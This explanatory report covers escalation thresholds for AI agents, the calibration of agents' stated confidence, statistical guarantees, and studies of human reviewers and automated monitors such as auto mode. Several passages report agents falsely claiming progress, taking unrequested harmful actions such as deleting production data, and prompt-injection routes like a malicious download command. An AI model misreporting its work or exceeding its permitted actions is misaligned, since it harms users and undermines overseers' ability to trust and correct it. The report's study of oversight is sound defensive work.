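|---|---|
| Below 95% | 60 |
| 95% to 99% | 140 |
| Above 99% | 800 |

The cost formula gives a threshold of 99 per cent, which sends 200 refunds a day to review. If the staff can review only 60, the threshold has to fall to 95 per cent. One more review would then cost $5 and prevent an expected loss of up to $25, so the retailer should probably hire more reviewers. If the 140 unreviewed refunds average 97 per cent confidence, the expected loss from them is $2,100 a day, and reviewing them all would cost $700.

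Confidence alone is a poor way to choose which cases to review when some errors cost more than others. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of a $20 action has an expected loss of $4, while one that is 99.9 per cent sure of a $50,000 action has an expected loss of $50. The $50,000 action should therefore go to the reviewer first, even though the agent is more confident about it.

The period over which the retailer counts its review capacity also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases each person can receive in a batch, such as one working day's cases. A monthly allowance of 1,200 reviews averages 60 per day over 20 working days, but it would permit 400 on the Monday after a sale.

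*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lowers the threshold as the queue for human review grows. It replaces the review cost with M, which is the review cost plus the cost of the extra delay that one more request causes, so the threshold becomes 1 − M/c_w. With nobody waiting, M might be $5, and the threshold for a $500 error would be 99 per cent. If another request would cause $20 worth of delay, M is $25 and the threshold is 95 per cent. In simulations with mathematical and medical questions, this approach generally did far better than methods that ignored the queue when reviewers could not clear each request before the next arrived.

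In this model, the system has to accept the AI's answer when the queue is full. That may be tolerable for a question-answering service, but it is a bad rule for an agent that can move money, because anyone could get a payment through unchecked by flooding the reviewers with requests. An agent can instead do nothing until a reviewer is free.

Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback. Their system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the answer to an expert. If it overestimates the AI's accuracy on one type of case too early, it stops sending those cases to experts and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough cases have been reviewed. The retailer could get similar protection by having staff check a random sample of the refunds the agent made without asking.

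### Delay and reversal

Delay can add to the cost of asking. If an hour's delay on a refund costs the retailer $15 in follow-up calls, asking costs $20, including the reviewer's time. The threshold falls to 96 per cent for a $500 error and to zero for a $20 error, so the agent should never ask about small refunds, though the retailer can still audit them afterwards.

The formula also assumes that wrong actions can't be undone. Suppose the retailer holds each refund for a few hours before paying it. During the hold, an automatic check finds 90 per cent of the errors, which staff can cancel for $2 each. The average cost of a mistake falls from $500 to about $52, and the threshold drops from 99 to about 90 per cent. Making an action temporarily reversible may avoid more reviews than making the agent more accurate, but only if a person or an automatic check looks for errors before the hold ends.

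### Fifty steps in a row

A threshold that looks strict for one action can be loose for a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, it gets all of them right about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). To reach 95 per cent for the whole task, it needs about 99.9 per cent at each step.

Real steps are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason, so its errors cluster in a few bad runs. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, the chance of a flawless run could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent, depending on how the errors are distributed across runs. The 60 per cent figure also applies only if no error is corrected. If an automatic test catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which is enough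 to meet the 95 per cent target.

Applying the formula step by step can also give a poor answer. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any error ruins it at a cost of $500, a review costs $5, and the agent is just over 99 per cent sure at each step. The agent never asks, and the expected loss is about $197. Reviewing every step would cost more, at $250. But if nothing takes effect until the end, one careful $20 review of the finished work would probably be better than either. A developer has to choose when the agent asks as well as how sure it must be, and the best time for a review is often just before the first irreversible step.

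### Asking partway through

An agent often learns more about its chances of being right as it works. Suppose the refund agent is 90 per cent sure that a customer has returned a $500 coat. Under the formula, the agent should ask a person, at a cost of $5. But it could look up the parcel scan for 10 cents, and nine times out of ten the scan would confirm the return. If the agent asks only when the scan doesn't confirm it, the average cost is 60 cents.

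Statisticians call this a stopping problem. At each point the agent can stop and hand over the task, or use more resources on another step and decide again with better information. Shaikh applies the idea to a small model that writes an answer piece by piece and can pass the task to a stronger model at any time. The small model's software keeps a running estimate of whether the final answer will be correct. It learns from past runs how to update this estimate using signals such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words.

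At the last step there is nothing more to learn, so the threshold is q − c_l/c_w, as before. Earlier in the task, it is better to hand over if further steps would use a lot of resources on an attempt that will probably fail, but better to wait if those steps use few resources and are informative. The best threshold can therefore rise, fall or do both during a task.

In Shaikh's simulation, each step carried a small penalty and the stronger model was right 90 per cent of the time. The best threshold rose from 2 to 8 per cent during the work, then jumped to 75 per cent at the end. This policy handed over 40 per cent of tasks and got 96.0 per cent right. A simpler rule, which ignored what later steps might reveal, handed over 68 per cent and got 93.4 per cent right. These accuracy figures are inflated because the simulated stronger model did equally well on easy and hard tasks.

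Shaikh also tried a simplified version, with a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3 per cent alone and the larger one 80.9 per cent. Together they solved 74.7 per cent. The larger one took over on 37 per cent of tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through. The pair generated slightly less text than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many attempts that were going badly. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks the small model failed, so it succeeded less often on the tasks that most needed help. The test used one pair of models and one run, and did not try the changing threshold.

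Consulting a person takes longer and costs more than consulting a stronger model, and the person has to read what the agent has done so far, so the trade-off would be different. More importantly, a half-written program does nothing until someone runs it, whereas an agent's next step might be a payment. Waiting for more evidence makes sense while the agent is looking things up, but not if the next step is the one it is unsure about.

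### When a hard limit is better

A threshold based on average cost suits losses that a firm can absorb repeatedly. Suppose a $50,000 mistake would close a small shop. If a review costs $5, the formula lets the agent act without one when it is at least 99.99 per cent sure. If the agent takes 2,000 such actions in a year, each at exactly that confidence, the shop has about an 18 per cent chance of closing. The owner would be right to forbid the action or require approval every time, even though the reviews cost more than the average loss they prevent.

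A hard limit is also better when nobody can estimate the probability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent is right at least 99 per cent of the time, a developer needs about 300 cases in a row without an error. For 99.99 per cent it takes about 30,000, which could be many years of product recalls. A new tool has no record. Past cases are also a poor guide to prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the inputs and can keep trying until the agent is confidently wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. At 99.99 per cent, even a tiny error can change the decision.

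Transaction caps and confidence thresholds work well together. If the payment system refuses any refund above $200 that the agent issues without approval, a single mistake costs at most about $200 and the threshold never needs to exceed 97.5 per cent. About 120 error-free cases would support that figure. The retailer would still need its daily limit to contain losses from repeated mistakes.

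## Can an agent's stated confidence be relied on?

The threshold formula compares an agent's probability of being right with a figure calculated from costs. The retailer can work out its costs, but the probability has to come from the agent or from software that monitors it. In tests published in 2026, agents' stated confidence was usually much too high to use as a probability, but it sometimes still helped identify which pieces of work were more likely to be wrong.

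### Stated and actual accuracy

Suppose the invented retailer checks 1,000 past refunds and groups them by the confidence the agent stated at the time.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The agent is overconfident at every level. Its expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is 6.4 percentage points (0.064). This is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with larger groups given more weight.

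Even a small gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy can be expensive. If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $5, the confidence threshold is 99 per cent, so the agent would pay the 600 refunds in the top row without asking. With perfect calibration, 6 of them would be wrong and would cost $3,000, the same as reviewing all 600. In fact 30 are wrong, and they cost $15,000.

The retailer could recalibrate the agent's figures by reading 99 per cent as 95, 90 as 80 and 70 as 60. But then no refund reaches the threshold, and a person has to review all 1,000. To save any reviews, the retailer must be able to use the agent's confidence to distinguish a group of refunds that are at least 99 per cent safe.

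Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still fail to discriminate. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) rescaled one small coding model's confidence to match its record on Python tasks. The calibration error was only 0.002, but the AUROC was 0.52. The model solved about 36 per cent of the tasks, so assigning 36 per cent confidence to every task would also be accurate on average, but it wouldn't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check.

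### Where the figure comes from

An agent's confidence figure can come from four main sources, which measure different things. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares what each one requires.

| Source | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model's wording was | Access to the probabilities |
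| The model's own statement | The model's estimate, in words or numbers | An extra line in the prompt |
| Agreement | How often repeated attempts give the same answer | Several attempts at each decision |
| A trained estimator | How closely a run resembles past successes | Past runs with known outcomes |

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives a confidence figure with almost no extra computation, but most commercial services do not give developers these probabilities. The figure also measures how predictable the wording is, and much of a refund request is fixed format, which is easy to predict whether or not the amount is right. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports that long reasoning can make a small model increasingly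 confident in a poor action, so that it stops asking for help when it most needs it.

Comparing an agent's repeated attempts at the same task reveals unstable answers. If the agent calculates the same refund eight times and gets five different amounts, a person should review it. But if it misreads the returns policy in the same way each time, all eight attempts will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error. The repeated attempts also have to be dry runs so that the retailer doesn't pay the refund eight times.

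A trained estimator learns from outcomes. Mammen and colleagues trained one on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while choosing each action. In tests of three small models on three kinds of coding task, estimators of this type had the best AUROC in all nine combinations. One version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, while token probabilities scored between 0.45 and 0.70. Developers who rent a model from another company usually can't see its internal activity. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses features of the whole run, such as how token-level confidence changes from step to step. It scored between 0.58 and 0.80 in the comparison by Mammen and colleagues.

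A single confidence figure also doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts look suitable or because the user never gave a size, and only the user can supply the size. Matsnev has the agent report two figures, one for its chosen action and one for how completely the user has specified the request. When the second figure shows that details are missing, software has the agent ask the user for them. This made agents better at recognising unclear requests. On one benchmark's combined score for misses and needless questions, they improved on the stronger of two single-figure methods by an average of 36 per cent.

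### Confidence on long tasks

On multi-step tasks, stated confidence was often more than double the actual success rate. The table uses results from two studies.

| Agent | Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software changes, after completion | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Same | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 61% | 27% |
| Five open-weight models | Web research, halfway | 77% | 31% |
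| Same five models | Web research, at the end | 65% | 31% |

The software results come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model read each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked. Newer models have replaced those tested, which were leading models at the start of 2026, so the exact gaps between estimated and actual success are out of date. The reviewing copy could also barely tell working changes from broken ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Rescaling the estimates cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error to 0.01, but it could not make them better at separating working changes from broken ones.

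The web research results are more encouraging. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence at every step of long searches. The confidence stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities and generally better than agreement among eight attempts. Halfway through, the average was only about 0.60. Agents often switched lines of search, so an early figure might refer to an approach unrelated to the final answer.

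The usefulness of an escalation rule depends on when the agent's confidence is read. Halfway through a run, a rule that flags any stated confidence below 90 per cent caught 96 per cent of failures, but it did so by flagging nearly every run. Of the runs it flagged, 64 per cent went on to fail, compared with 62 per cent of all runs. At the end, the same rule caught 76 per cent of failures, and 88 per cent of the runs it flagged were failures. The best time to read an agent's confidence is therefore probably after it has prepared an action but before it carries it out.

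Confidence at the end was informative in one study and nearly worthless in the other, possibly in part because the copies judging software changes could read the code but not run it. When Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, where agents could see the results of their own commands, AUROC at the end was between 0.79 and 0.87. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) similarly found that tools that gather evidence made agents severely overconfident, while tools that verify results kept agents' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. For example, reading ten web pages about a returns policy may make an agent more confident without making it more accurate, whereas a lookup in the payment records can show that it is wrong.

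A drop in an agent's confidence can also be uninformative. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97 per cent of runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A rule that escalates when confidence drops would have interrupted both successful and failed runs.

Reviewing agents estimate a fix's chance of working more accurately when they are told to find bugs than when they are asked for an ordinary review. In one task, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary review had given it an 85 per cent chance of working. An agent told to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the new field, and gave the fix a 25 per cent chance. Across all tasks, the bug-finding instruction cut Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. GPT improved only because its estimates were generally lower, and rescaling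 lowers them more effectively. The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

Agents can also misjudge what they have already done. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which some actions silently failed or earlier work came undone. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when completed work had been undone. Their confidence was still somewhat useful for telling right judgments from wrong ones. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an agent that reports a refund as paid after the payment system has dropped the request. Checking the payment record would catch this error.

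Smaller models seem to be worse at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Every model lowered its prediction on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than its success rate fell.

### Eight models and recorded human decisions

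An agent's actions can also reveal its confidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the experiment that measured eight models' thresholds to estimate the models' confidence as well. The records covered hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity, and film ratings. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas, served as a side test.

Each trial had two turns. The model made a prediction in the first, then saw it in the second and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy figure in the hint that came with most cases to see how each model's escalation rate changed.

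The models' thresholds, the points at which they escalated half the time, ranged from about 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, and neither model size nor family predicted them. Qwen3.5-397B had a higher threshold (81 per cent) than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B (56 per cent), but GPT-5-mini's threshold was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then removed the hints. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it had with a hint that it was 90 per cent accurate, they inferred that it was behaving as if it were 90 per cent accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent. The inference is indirect and some of the escalation curves were uneven, so individual figures are less reliable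 than the overall pattern.

A good average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to the actual 78, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A retailer that tested such a model on all its customer requests together might find no bias, even if the model was overconfident about refunds and underconfident about address changes.

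### What a biased estimate costs

The paper's second theorem concerns an agent that uses the best threshold, τ*, but whose confidence estimates are all off by the same amount, μ. If its true chance of being right is p, it reports p + μ, so it behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold of τ* − μ. The theorem shows that expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

The proof looks at what happens to the expected cost C when the threshold τ moves slightly:

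C′(τ) = f(τ)[c_l − (1 − τ)c_w]

Here f(τ) is how common cases are at confidence τ, c_l is the cost of a review and c_w is the cost of an error. Below τ*, the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a review, so C′ is negative and lowering the threshold further adds cost. Above τ*, a review costs more than the expected cost of an error, so raising the threshold further adds cost.

For the retailer with 1,000 refunds a day, where an error costs $500 and a review costs $5, the threshold τ* is 99 per cent. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by four percentage points, it in effect applies a 95 per cent threshold and skips 140 reviews a day. Those reviews would have cost $700 and prevented $2,100 in expected losses, so the bias costs the retailer $1,400 a day.

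Underconfidence can cost even more, because when the threshold is very high, a slight understatement can stop the agent from handling any refunds alone. If it understates its chances of being right by one percentage point, its effective threshold is 100 per cent, and the 800 refunds it should have handled alone also go to reviewers. If those refunds were on average 99.8 per cent likely to be right, the extra reviews would cost $4,000 a day and prevent only $800 in errors, for a net cost of $3,200 a day.

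A constant bias is easy to correct once measured. The theorem does not cover a bias that varies with the kind of case, as GPT-5-mini's did, and no single correction would remove it.

### Training a model to use or estimate a probability

The models chose better when they knew the costs and could reason at length. But the hint gave them the accuracy figure in all those tests, so they improved in how they used a probability they already had. Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted better but also escalated less.

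The same is true of the later training on worked examples. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that what Qwen learned carried over to film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 per cent. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up the accuracy figures, which were typically between 75 and 85 per cent.

Even the 84 per cent figure overstates the model's performance. Training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one, and a high threshold can hide this. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98 per cent, and any invented figure below that leads the agent to ask. If an error costs only four times as much, the threshold is 75 per cent, so an invented 80 per cent leads the agent to act whether or not it should. At that ratio, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

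Teaching a model to estimate requires feedback from real outcomes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its confidence, c, at each step of a simulated household task. When the task ended, the outcome Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

The agent gets a higher average reward for stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 70 per cent, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 70 per cent and 0.70 for stating 100 per cent. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

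Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. The retailer might get an agent that is rightly cautious about all gift returns but can't tell which ones it got wrong. Its caution would still help direct reviews, though reviewers would see many correct gift refunds.

### Guarantees from past cases

A developer doesn't have to take the agent's figure as a probability. It can serve as a score, with past outcomes used to set the cut-off. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this with a mathematical guarantee. The basic version has four steps:

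1. Set aside past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case by how badly the right answer fitted the model's output, for example one minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off. For a 90 per cent guarantee with 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, keep every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

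The resulting set contains the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that guarantees of this kind do not depend on how good the model is. A poor model produces larger sets. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes an escalation rule based on the sets, in which the system accepts an answer only if it is the only one in the set. The retailer's agent would therefore pay if the set contained only "pay", but a person would decide if it contained both "pay" and "refuse".

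The 90 per cent applies to all cases together, so accuracy can be lower in the cases where the agent acts alone. Suppose half the refunds produce a single answer and the other half produce both. The sets with both answers are always right, so all the errors can fall in the half where the agent acts alone, and 20 per cent of those refunds could be wrong.

Conformal risk control sets a limit on harm directly. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to an agent that operates a phone. A separately trained model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score, and the agent may proceed only if the score is at or below a cut-off. The developer takes n past actions labelled as harmful or harmless and chooses the highest cut-off for which

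(H + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where H is the number of harmful actions the cut-off would let through and α is the acceptable rate of harm. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1 per cent, H can be at most 9.

Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful actions as a share of everything the agent proposes, including actions it is not allowed to take. They say a 1 per cent limit means that, on average, no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful. But if the agent carries out only half of its proposals, 2 per cent of the actions it takes could be harmful.

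### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, which a 2021 paper of the same name introduced, can check several requirements at once. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each possible setting as a claim to test against data. Farzaneh and Simeone use it for a small model that runs on a local device and can pass difficult steps to a larger model elsewhere. In their programming test, the pair had to solve at least 69 per cent of problems and pass on no more than 70 per cent of them. The procedure went as follows:

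1. They listed 45 combinations of two thresholds, one for when to stop reasoning and one for when to pass a problem on.
2. They ran each combination on the same 154 problems.
3. For each, they calculated how likely such a good result would be if the combination actually fell short of a requirement.
4. They accepted only combinations for which that probability was below 0.10/45, or about 0.0022. Testing 45 combinations gives luck 45 chances, so each one has to meet a stricter standard.
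5. Among those that passed, they chose the one that needed the least reasoning.

In one run, the small model working alone solved 119 of the 154 problems, or 77 per cent, which is well above 69 per cent. But a model with a true success rate of 69 per cent would solve at least that many with a probability of 0.013, which was too high to pass the test. A combination that solved 123 passed, with a probability of 0.0018. The test guarantees, with at least 90 per cent probability, that the chosen combination meets both requirements.

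The guarantee is only as useful as its requirements, and on a question-answering test the required success rate was just 22 per cent. On the programming problems, the chosen combinations solved an average of 71.4 per cent, about the same as the small model alone. Their main advantage was that they used 64 per cent less reasoning. The larger model alone solved 81 per cent.

If no combination passes, this system lets the small model continue without help, which keeps costs down. An agent that pays refunds should instead ask a person every time.

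Some targets also require a minimum amount of escalation, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows. Suppose an agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases, and the retailer will accept errors in only a share α of those it handles alone. Even if it escalated only cases that it would have got wrong, the share it escalates would have to be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

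An agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and has a target error rate of 1 per cent must pass on at least 9.1 per cent of its cases. A real agent will have to pass on more, because it can't identify its errors perfectly.

### When new cases differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble past ones. The usual condition is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A sale, a new returns policy or a new type of fraud can break it. An attacker can also break it by deliberately choosing inputs that the agent handles badly.

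When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past cases that resemble current use, such as actions in the apps people now use most. This helps if the mix of cases has changed and the developer can measure the change, but it can't help with kinds of cases missing from the records.

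Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average and may fail for a particular group. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with a limited sample. If 95 per cent of refunds are for clothes, a system could meet a 1 per cent error limit overall while getting 10 per cent of electronics refunds wrong. The retailer can calibrate electronics separately, but with far fewer cases to work with.

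### How many cases a threshold needs

High thresholds require a lot of evidence. If an agent's true error rate is ε, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent standard is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small error rates, that gives

ε ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact test that Farzaneh and Simeone use for success rates gives the same result when there are no failures.

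| Accuracy to support | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

After a single error, the retailer would need many more cases, about 47,000, to support 99.99 per cent. The cases also have to come from those the threshold would let through. A million correct $20 refunds are little evidence of how the agent would handle a product recall.

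Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. Even if the sample contains no harmful actions, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be no greater than the limit, where n is the number of cases, so a limit of 0.01 per cent needs at least 9,999 cases. The guarantee holds on average over the samples a developer might have drawn, so it does not give 95 per cent confidence that the cut-off from a particular sample is safe.

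An agent that handles ten large batches of refunds a month would need 250 years to complete 30,000 error-free cases. The retailer would have replaced the model long before then, and the old model's record would not show how accurate the new model was. A stated confidence of 99.99 per cent for a rare action is therefore a guess that nobody can check in practice.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The calculations so far have assumed that someone knows whether each past action was right, but often nobody does. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes get recorded. If the agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the retailer never learns whether the claim was valid. If the agent pays, the retailer may hear about only some of the mistakes.

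Suppose the agent pays 10,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong, 60 too large and 40 too small. Thirty-six of the underpaid customers complain, and none of the overpaid customers do. The retailer's records show 36 errors and an accuracy of 99.64 per cent, when the true figure is 99 per cent. A developer who calibrated the agent on these records would make it overconfident, particularly about refunds that are too large.

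Kotte found that adaptive thresholds can also fail when outcomes are missing. One method adjusted its threshold after each answer but received no outcomes for the cases it had declined to answer. It missed its target in the same 14 of 16 tests as a fixed threshold, whatever the size of its adjustments. A monitor that received every outcome, including those of the declined cases, certified none of the 16.

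Random checks of the actions that went ahead can show how often they were wrong, but the results need to be weighted by the share of actions checked. Suppose reviewers check all 200 low-confidence refunds and find 20 errors, then check 40 of the 800 high-confidence ones and find 1. Each of those 40 represents 20 refunds, so the best estimate is 20 errors among the high-confidence refunds and 40 in all 1,000, or 4 per cent. Combining the checks without weighting them would give 21 errors in 240 cases, or 8.8 per cent, because low-confidence refunds are overrepresented.

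Random checks have the same sample-size problem. At $5 each, the 30,000 checks needed to support a 99.99 per cent threshold would cost about $150,000, even if reviewers found no errors. The checks also rely on the reviewer's judgement. If a reviewer approves a wrong refund, it is recorded as a success and will count in the next calibration as evidence that the agent can be trusted with more.

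## Do people catch the errors they are asked to review?

Every escalation rule relies on the reviewer to notice when the agent is wrong. The Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings did not notice the error, but that is a single case. In a much larger test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

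Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment with a programming agent that asked for permission before running commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one routine prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

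In Anthropic's head-to-head comparison, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on top of auto mode. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

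The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many. But some of the fall could reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, because people who click quickly may get through more prompts and Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

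### Why the testers may have been unusually careless

With 1,053 testers, chance alone is unlikely to move the 13.6 per cent figure outside about 12 to 16 per cent. A bigger concern is whether the testers behaved as they would at work. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and some may have assumed that a command in a test environment was harmless. Developers working with a real customer database might read more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline.

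Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in the same experiment, so the study compares only misses. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably suits an automatic check. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode let through most unauthorised actions when requests had unclear limits.

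The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the day after the announcement that auto mode was better than constant approvals but still missed 11 per cent. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a command that actually runs a malicious program. He did not see how auto mode could prevent this. A person would probably miss it too, because the command looks like an ordinary download.

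### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. This rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does more than they wanted, even if neither problem is dangerous. The two rates show how often people object, but not how many errors they catch.

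Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

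This evidence comes from real work, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more chances to do serious damage, regardless of which check works better.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Applying Anthropic's percentages would give 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have a higher overall rate of known harmful sessions, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions were harmful. Randomly assigning users to a mode and checking a random sample of all their sessions would settle the question.

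### Independent studies of reviewers

Studies from outside Anthropic also find that people miss many errors, though the share varies widely with the task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

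Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

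A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. One participant in an earlier round of interviews recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A long run of correct work may make people less careful.

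Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed each action before it ran blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study.

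Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Yan's session was also short, with participants spending an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions.

Some of Yan's "misses" may have been reasonable choices. Under per-action approval, 88 per cent of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers might welcome it. Only 21 per cent let the assistant announce their trip publicly.

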